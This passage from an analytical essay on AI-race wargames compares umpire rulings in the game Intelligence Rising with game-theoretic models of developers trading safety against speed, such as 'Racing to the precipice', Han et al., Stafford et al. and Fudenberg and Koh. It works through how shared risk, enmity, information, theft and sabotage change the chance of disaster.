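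Hardly anyone has an opinion about w itself, but umpires can estimate how likely one system is to be safe if the other turns out to be unsafe. Under this rule, that chance should be 0.8(1 − w). The choice flips at 50%, so an umpire who gives a higher figure should favour the merger. The umpires in the sample record said 40%, so their w is 0.5, and two separate systems would both be safe 72% of the time. By their own odds, the joint project that gave the game its good ending was slightly riskier than two separate systems.

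The other numbers are uncertain as well. The next table gives the value of w above which separate projects are safer:

| Chance that each separate system is safe | Joint project 65% safe | Joint project 70% safe | Joint project 75% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.73 | Never safer |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 85% | Always safer | Always safer | 0.22 |

Raising each separate system's chance of being safe from 80% to 85% can affect the result more than anything the umpires believe about shared causes. The result also depends on the form of the rule. If one safe system were enough to contain an unsafe one, two projects at 80% would bring a good ending between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on w, which is always better than a joint project at 70%.

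### Choices that hold up

This is a small case of exploratory modelling, in which analysts run a model under many combinations of assumptions, instead of choosing the most likely set, and look for choices that do reasonably well under most of them. Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, argues that modellers should take uncertainty seriously from the outset, and criticises organisations for "obsessing on standard cases". In the example, the standard case has separate dice.

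"Holding up" can mean different things, however. With the original numbers, the joint project guarantees a 70% chance of a good ending, while separate projects might offer only 64%, so a government that wants the highest guaranteed chance would merge. But if it merges and the risks turn out to be fully shared, it gives up 10 points, whereas it can lose at most 6 by staying separate. A government that wants to limit how much it could lose by choosing wrongly should therefore stay separate.

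Sometimes a new option is better than either. Suppose the teams build one system together and pay outsiders to inspect it, which raises its chance of being safe to 82%. The joint project is then better than two separate projects at 80% each for every value of w. If the separate projects are at 85% each, the joint project is still better unless w is above about 0.76.

Players are good at thinking of options like this, so a game can improve a model. *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (Davis, 2017) describes a cycle that RAND tried on planning for a crisis in Korea. The researchers first built a model from theory. They then designed a game about the things the model handled least well, such as what options leaders have and how they would judge them, and ran it in Seoul. The game confirmed much of the model but also revealed shortcomings, so the researchers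 added options and considerations and planned more rounds.

For the joint project, the first model would be the equation with w. Players would then negotiate over the two projects, and somebody might propose the inspection, which the analysts would add to the equation before the next game. The analysts would learn very little about w from the game, because players know no more than the umpires about whether two systems would fail together.

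Davis recommends the cycle for subjects where a model already captures a lot of knowledge. He prefers other approaches where no good model exists or where the main aim is to find new ideas. Much of an AI race falls into this second group, so for those parts organisers could start with a free game and use its log to write the first model. *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (Davis, 2022) presents the cycle as one of several ways to connect games with other analysis.

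### Objections to writing rules down

Logging every ruling in full could take almost half of a four-hour session. Four teams taking two actions per turn over seven turns produce 56 rulings, which would take 112 minutes to record at two minutes each. A shorter log would record only the eight most important rulings in full. The rest would get ten seconds each, enough to note the odds and a few words. This would take 24 minutes, or a tenth of the session, and a second person could do the writing. Umpires will sometimes misjudge which rulings are important, so an audio recording is a useful backup. Challenges should wait until after play because, as Turnitsa warns, discussing rulings during the game delays all the participants as well as the umpires.

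Players may also exploit a rule they know. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computerised training game with his radars off. He had noticed that the program switched from two-minute to 30-second turns when missiles were on the way, so he waited for the change, then turned on his radars and fired at the missiles. Players in an AI race could similarly exploit the dice rules for safety research by leaving the research until the last turn.

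Organisers can tell players roughly what their characters would know, including which factors matter and the approximate odds, and publish the exact numbers afterwards. This also makes players more willing to accept an unlikely result as bad luck. When a player finds a trick, the organisers should ask whether a real company could use it. If so, they have learned something about AI races. Otherwise, they have found a mistake in the rule, one that a free umpire could make for years without anyone noticing.

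More seriously, written rules may discourage inventive moves. Weuve and colleagues observe that models steer play towards whatever they handle well. A team that sees a price list of safety technologies, for example, may never propose an international inspectorate. Umpires can reduce the problem by accepting moves outside the rules and marking them "no rule" in the log. If 20 of 56 rulings have that mark, the written rules cover only part of the game, and the designers know what to work on next. Rules can also cover subjects less tangible than gunfire. RAND's *The Information Warfighter Exercise Wargame* contains a full ruleset, with a formal adjudication process, for a US Marine Corps exercise in which two teams compete to influence people and control information.

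Finally, a fitted rule can look more exact than the judgements behind it. If three umpires give odds of 60, 70 and 75% and a formula gives 71.3%, the extra digits add no information. The formula may also fail outside the cases used to fit it. At 10 points per safety technology, a game with nine technologies would give a system a 110% chance of being safe. Analysts should round the results, give the range of the umpires' odds, and say which situations the rule covers.

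Even so, an unproven rule can be useful. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, points out that most of the central models in combat analysis have never been adequately tested against reality and never will be, yet people can still put them to good use. For example, the figure of 0.375 doesn't measure how often real AI systems would fail together, but umpires can use it to see whether a disagreement matters. Two umpires who put w at 0.5 and 0.9 can stop arguing, because both should keep the projects separate. If they put it at 0.3 and 0.5, the answer depends on which of them is right.

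## How do the rulings compare with published models of AI races?

To model an AI race without players or an umpire, a researcher writes down what each team wants, what it can do and what would result, then works out mathematically what the teams would choose. Researchers have published such models since at least 2013. They can add a game's rule to one of these models and calculate how it changes the teams' incentives, which is hard to see from a few sessions of play.

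### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because nobody switches their systems on.

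A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose Alphabet's capability is higher than Tencent's by Δ, and both teams know this. If Alphabet chooses safety s, Tencent can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. It can also win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. Tencent therefore gains nothing by cutting safety if:

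s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, Alphabet can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving Tencent a reason to overtake. If Alphabet chose 0.6, Tencent's payoff would be 0.3 from losing and almost 0.4 from winning, so Tencent would cut its safety and overtake. At 0.4, Tencent gets 0.2 either way. Tencent's own safety level in equilibrium is 0.2, just high enough to lose. If Tencent were more careful than that, Alphabet would raise its safety too, and Tencent would again be tempted to overtake.

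Alphabet wins, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Both teams would be better off with complete safety. Alphabet would still win and would get 1 instead of 0.4, and Tencent would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But Tencent could then do even better by cutting corners, so the teams can't maintain complete safety without an agreement.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, Δ/e, for the leader's safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a more general version of the model and also gives the follower's safety, (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.2 with these numbers.

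### Putting a game's rule into the model

In Intelligence Rising, every deployed RTAI system has to be safe to avoid disaster. If Alphabet and Tencent both deploy at the safety levels they chose above, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. This rule raises the risk of disaster from 60% to 92%.

That calculation holds the teams' choices fixed, but they made those choices under the old rule. A safety level of 0.2 did Tencent no harm when its system stayed switched off, but under the game's rule it would ruin whatever Tencent hoped to gain from coming second.

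Both teams' payoffs now depend on both systems. The winner gets the product of the two safety levels on average, and the loser gets 1 − e times that product. Suppose Alphabet has to commit first, at safety s. If Tencent accepts defeat, it wants its own system to be completely safe, which gives it (1 − e)s. If it overtakes, it gets about (s − Δ)s. Tencent therefore accepts defeat if:

1 − e ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ 1 − e + Δ

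With the same numbers, Alphabet can now operate at a safety level of 0.7. Tencent takes every precaution or doesn't deploy, which has the same effect in this model. The risk of disaster is 30%, compared with 60% under the original rule, even if Alphabet committed first. So the game's rule halves the risk once the teams respond to it, although it seemed to make the race far more dangerous.

This result holds only if the follower cares how the race ends. If enmity is 1, Tencent gains nothing when Alphabet wins and the race ends well, so it has no reason to make its own system safe. Intelligence Rising doesn't reward second place, which may push its players towards high enmity. That would help explain why no team that was ready to deploy held back.

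The order of moves also matters. Teams in the game commit at the same time, and the only pair of fixed choices that neither team then wants to leave is for both to take no precautions, since care is worthless if the other system is certain to fail. At higher safety levels, the teams' best responses form a cycle. If Tencent is completely safe, Alphabet wants to be too. Tencent then cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and overtakes, Alphabet cuts slightly to get back in front, and this continues until Tencent would rather give up and be safe again. Real players might end up anywhere in this cycle, so one session would be poor evidence about the next.

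Letting the loser's safety count can make teams less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both states test dangerous technology along the way, and the chance of avoiding disaster is a weighted average of their safety levels. They find that states choose less safety in this version, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and is tempted to rely on the other's.

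The difference comes from averaging in place of multiplying. The next table uses the enmity (0.9) and range of capabilities (0 to 1.44) from one of their examples, for two teams that don't know anyone's capability, with the highest score always winning:

| What decides whether the ending is good | Safety each team chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's system | 0.80 | 20% |
| The average of both systems | 0.44 | 56% |
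| Both systems must be safe | 0.88 | 23% |

Under the average, a careful team can partly make up for a careless one. When both systems must be safe, it can't, so each team takes more care. An umpire who rules that safe AIs can partly contain an unsafe one has moved the game towards the middle row. That ruling may make one team's carelessness less harmful, but it would also give the players less reason to be careful.

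### Does greater danger slow the race?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that teams would keep racing however terrible the possible disaster, contrary to what many people expect. Each team compares deploying with letting its rival deploy. If the danger is the same either way, and everyone suffers equally from a disaster whoever causes it, the harm cancels out and only the prize is left to consider. Under some conditions, teams deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region" and finds that the region grows as the disaster gets worse.

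The argument assumes that a team's own restraint does not reduce the risk. In a game, whether this is true depends on how the umpire rolls the dice. Suppose Tencent is certain to deploy a system with an 80% chance of being safe, and Alphabet is deciding whether to deploy one too. A win is worth 1, a good ending in second place is worth 0.5, and a disaster is worth −D. If Alphabet deploys, it has an even chance of coming first.

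| Umpire's rule | If Alphabet deploys | If Alphabet holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dice | 0.48 − 0.36D | 0.40 − 0.20D |
| One roll for both | 0.60 − 0.20D | 0.40 − 0.20D |

If the umpire makes one roll for both systems, D cancels out, as in Tan's argument, and Alphabet should deploy however bad a disaster would be. If the umpire rolls separately for each, a second system adds 16 percentage points of risk, and Alphabet should hold back when a disaster would be more than half as bad as a win would be good. An umpire may choose between these rules for convenience, but the choice determines whether fear of disaster can give any player a reason to hold back.

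Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that danger can slow a race. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development until safety research catches up. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at a steady rate, slower than a racing firm. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a constant threat of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the leader slows to match safety, the threat disappears.

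Suppose that a year of racing adds 20% to a firm's profits, a year of racing by its rival takes off 10%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. In the simplest version of the model, the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is:

- Below a 5% risk of disaster per year, the firms race. When both race, their profits grow by 10% a year, compared with 5% when both keep pace with safety, and the extra growth is worth more than the risk it brings.
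- Above 10% per year, racing is no longer stable. A leader that slows to the speed of safety gives up 10 points of growth a year but avoids a larger risk, so slowing down pays for a while even if its rival never does.
- Between 5 and 10%, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Both would prefer to hold back, but neither can bring that about on its own.

In the middle range, one group of players might race while another group with the same rules and briefing cooperated. A facilitator who saw only the group that raced might conclude that competition makes racing inevitable.

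In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can become safer by waiting, because somebody else is doing the safety research. In Intelligence Rising, teams have to develop safety technologies through their own research, so a pause in which nobody does safety research wouldn't make any team safer. Players would therefore find a pause less attractive than the firms in the model do.

Tan also predicts that "warning shots", accidents too small to end the world, won't slow the race, because the prize for finishing first remains. But in early versions of Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues saw players agree more easily after a major accident. Unlike Tan's teams, those players could talk to each other. An accident may also have changed the players' goals or their beliefs about the technology, whereas the prize in Tan's model stays winner-takes-all whatever happens. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and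 Moon that Tan describes, restraint is stable once the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference between that model and his own to timing, because its players decide whether to race before the race has begun.

### When carelessness hurts mainly the careless

The danger in these models falls on everybody, whereas in the main model of *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an unsafe team risks only its own setback. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so nobody calculates an equilibrium. Instead, 100 developers race each other in pairs and tend to copy strategies that have done well. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start safe and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

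Unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones but have a chance p of losing everything they have gained. When the final prize is close, it outweighs anything the developers earn on the way, and two thresholds follow from simple arithmetic. Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish v times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. Everyone does better with safe development if:

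v(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/v

But a safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets nothing, because the unsafe one takes the whole prize. Over one race against each type, a safe developer earns half a prize in total and an unsafe one earns one and a half, before allowing for speed and setbacks. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if:

3v(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for both the individual and the group, so rules against it would do harm. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off with safe development, but unsafe development takes over, so regulation would help. Above 78%, developers are careful even without regulation. If the prize is a long way off, safe developers do much better, and Han and colleagues find that under some conditions a regulator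 should encourage more risk-taking.

Players of Intelligence Rising could hardly reach that last conclusion about RTAI, because an unsafe system makes everyone lose the game. It might be right for lesser technologies, such as the AI tutors or language products that teams develop along the way, if their failures mostly hurt the company that sells them. Han and colleagues report that their thresholds also hold when racers share the setbacks, so the game and the model differ partly because of the size of the disaster. In the model, racers can lose their winnings, but society survives to benefit from the faster progress.

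*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses an experimental version of this kind of race to study language models as players. Both companies can build up risk by developing unsafely, but only the winner, or tied winners, can suffer the setback. As in *Racing to the precipice*, a company that cuts corners and loses faces no penalty for the risk it took.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues reach a surprising result about information, which is that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. They compare three cases. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, everyone knows everything. With enmity at its maximum and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

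| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to. But more information doesn't always raise the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk with two teams is 78% when each knows only its own capability and 67% when everything is public.

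Extra teams usually add danger in the model, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, mainly the weak teams take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. In Intelligence Rising, a fourth deployer makes the ending worse because it adds another safety check. In both the game and the model, more teams often mean more danger, but for unrelated reasons.

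Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the result about information depends on luck. *Racing to the precipice* assumes that the highest score always wins, whereas their model lets the weaker state win sometimes. They use "decisiveness" to mean the extent to which a small lead settles the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time at a decisiveness of 6 and 99% of the time at 50. In one of their examples, public information is more dangerous than private information above a decisiveness of about 6 and safer below it. When luck plays a large part, a state gains little by cutting corners against a close rival.

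Research dice also leave a lot to luck. Suppose one team rolls four dice for the next technology and another rolls three, and a team succeeds if any of its dice shows a 5 or 6. When only one team succeeds in a turn, it is the larger team 63% of the time. An extra die gives only a modest advantage, which suggests that openness would make such a race safer. If the umpire instead always gave the technology to the team with more researchers, luck would play no part, and the same openness could make the race more dangerous when enmity is high.

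Fudenberg and Koh give another reason to favour openness. The firms in their model can respond to each other, whereas the teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose only once. If a firm's new models stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build a large lead before its rival notices, so holding back is harder to sustain. Over a middle range of risk, the firms can cooperate only if the delay before deployment is short enough.

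A treaty's verification rule sets a similar delay in a game. At the odds in the earlier treaty example, discovering a secret project would take five turns on average under weak verification and fewer than two under strong verification. With two-year turns, that is ten years compared with a little over three. Many games last only five to seven turns, so weak verification gives the other teams very little time to respond. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report frequent defections but not how often facilitators rolled for detection. If detection was slow, the defections are about what Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict.

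Detecting a rival's stop faster isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, speeding up the news somewhat can at first make matters worse, because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. A treaty in a game might create the same problem if each party agrees to pause only after another does.

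### Leaders and frustrated followers

In *Racing to the precipice*, a close race is more dangerous when capabilities are public, because the leader's safety is proportional to its lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a close race can be safer. In their model, two states gain knowledge by chance, one level at a time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The technology is completely safe at the third and highest level of knowledge.

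In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is far behind waits if it has little chance of winning. It gambles if it is hostile enough and its cruder technology might still win. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better, so the danger falls. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. A runner who is far behind gives up, and runners who are neck and neck may not risk getting caught cheating, but a runner who is slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner.

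This looks a lot like the runner-up's attacks on the leader in Intelligence Rising. In both cases the follower does something dangerous because it is unlikely to win otherwise. But the state in the model takes risks with its own technology, while the team in the game tries to stop the leader's. Helping the follower catch up might lead the state in the model to take fewer risks, but in the game it could just change which team is attacked.

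Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states use their most powerful technology whenever they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the follower may hold back, and above 20% the leader may too. A discovery that lowers the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the total risk, because states become willing to use technology they had been holding back. A discovery that lowered the risk per attempt to 1% would make the race safer overall.

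The published results from Intelligence Rising can't show this effect at the final step, because every team that was ready deployed anyway, so better safety technologies could only improve the odds. A facilitator could test for the effect by telling teams their exact chance of a safe system several turns before the end, varying the figure between groups, and seeing whether teams with better odds deploy sooner.

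### Games and models side by side

The main differences are these:

| Game or model | Who can cause a disaster | What speeds progress | What safety costs | What rivals know | Sabotage | How the race ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Every team that deploys | Researchers, dice, theft | Research effort | Public moves, and secrets that come out | Yes | Safe RTAI, a large lead, unsafe RTAI or global collapse |
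| AI Futures Project's exercise | AIs with bad goals | A timetable | Mostly delay | What players reveal | Yes | People or AIs end up in control |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner | Capability, fewer precautions | A lower score | Nothing, their own capability or everyone's | No | One team finishes first |
| Han and colleagues | Unsafe developers, mainly to themselves | Cutting corners | Money and speed | The opponent's last move | No | Someone completes the last step |
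| Stafford and colleagues | Either state | Chance | Waiting, or a weaker technology | Everyone's knowledge | No | One state wins or causes a disaster |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The winner, or both in one version | Capability, luck, fewer precautions | A lower score | Nothing, their own capability or everyone's | No | One state wins |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Whichever firm is ahead, once it passes safety | The firms' own choice of speed | Slower growth in profits | Everything, at once or after a delay | No | Only a disaster ends it |

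The models all leave out sabotage, which every game in the table allows. They also leave out theft, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets among the most common events across all their games. Adding sabotage and theft could change the models' results, and the model in *Racing to the precipice* is simple enough to show how.

In the earlier example, Alphabet leads by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, both teams know each other's capability, and only the winner's safety matters. If Tencent steals enough of Alphabet's code to halve the gap, and both teams then choose their safety again, Alphabet's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, and the value of the race to Tencent falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The theft leaves Tencent worse off because it makes the race closer but Tencent still loses. Stealing helps Tencent only if it ends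 up ahead by more than 0.1, which means changing the gap by more than 0.3 in total. The same holds for an attack that sets Alphabet back.

In a game, the umpire decides how much a theft or an attack changes the gap. An umpire who usually lets the thief catch up but not overtake makes theft a bad idea for a team that reasons like the ones in this model. Players still steal constantly. They may expect to overtake, or they may not realise that a closer race will make the leader less careful. The leader may also not become less careful, since real players don't recalculate their safety level after every move.

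*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes another role for sabotage in "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff like nuclear deterrence in which states hold back from destabilising AI projects because rivals could sabotage them. This works only if a state believes that racing will lead its rival to attack and that holding back will not. Intelligence Rising lets a team threaten sabotage, but the victory conditions give rivals reasons to attack a leader who is doing nothing dangerous, which weakens the leader's incentive to hold back.

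Games leave out things that the models handle well. Nobody in a four-hour session checks whether a team's choice was the best available, or what would happen if the team expected its rivals to respond. Players also have few chances to learn by repeating the game, while the simulated developers in Han and colleagues' model adjust over a very long run of races. The models don't include elections, quarrels between a president and a defence secretary, or any way for a player to propose something new. Most of them also produce a single winner, while in Intelligence Rising several teams often reached RTAI on the same turn.

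Umpires' rulings and published models both depend on how much a team minds losing, but neither can be used to determine it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A country that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so W plays the same role as enmity in *Racing to the precipice*. Facilitators could estimate enmity by asking teams, just before they deploy, what chance of disaster they would accept to win instead of letting a particular rival win safely. A team that would accept up to a 30% risk has an enmity of about 0.3 towards that rival.

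### How much is agreement worth?

Games and race models broadly agree that competition makes teams less careful. *Racing to the precipice* builds that conclusion into its score, c − s, in which precautions (s) slow a team down. If they didn't, the score would be c alone, every team would choose complete safety, and there would be no disasters however much the teams hated each other. In Intelligence Rising, safety also uses up research effort that a team could put into winning the race. The assumption that safety slows a team down may well be true, but the game and the model agree partly because their designers both made it.

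The two also share some history. *Racing to the precipice* was a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where designers later turned Intelligence Rising into a structured game. Armstrong and colleagues thank Anders Sandberg for discussions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list him as a participant in the 2019 design workshop. The models are also related to each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model generalises *Racing to the precipice*. A newer paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), describes competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and presents only its measurement of the mechanism's parts as new.

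A rough calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose somebody gives a claim even odds, and would triple the odds on learning that either a game or a model supported it. If the game and the model are independent, learning that both support the claim raises the odds to nine to one, or 90%. If both get the claim from the same assumption, the second adds nothing, and neither would ten more models with that assumption, so the odds stay at three to one, or 75%.

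Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their assumptions differ. The danger from a follower who is losing but not yet beaten appears in Stafford and colleagues' equations, in how people play Intelligence Rising, and in the experiment described earlier, in which pairs of people raced. The equations contain no human psychology, and the experiment had no facilitator. But all three reward winning, so we can learn little from them about a race between teams that would be content to come second.

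Disagreements can be more useful to a game designer, because they point to a particular rule. To check whether Intelligence Rising exaggerates the danger of several teams deploying, a designer could start with the three figures for Alphabet and Tencent: 60% if only the winner's system matters, 92% if both systems matter and neither team adjusts, and 30% if both matter and the follower adjusts. A facilitator could test which is closest to how people behave by telling a trailing team that the leader will deploy this turn, stating the odds that the leader's system is safe, and asking whether the team still wants to deploy its own.
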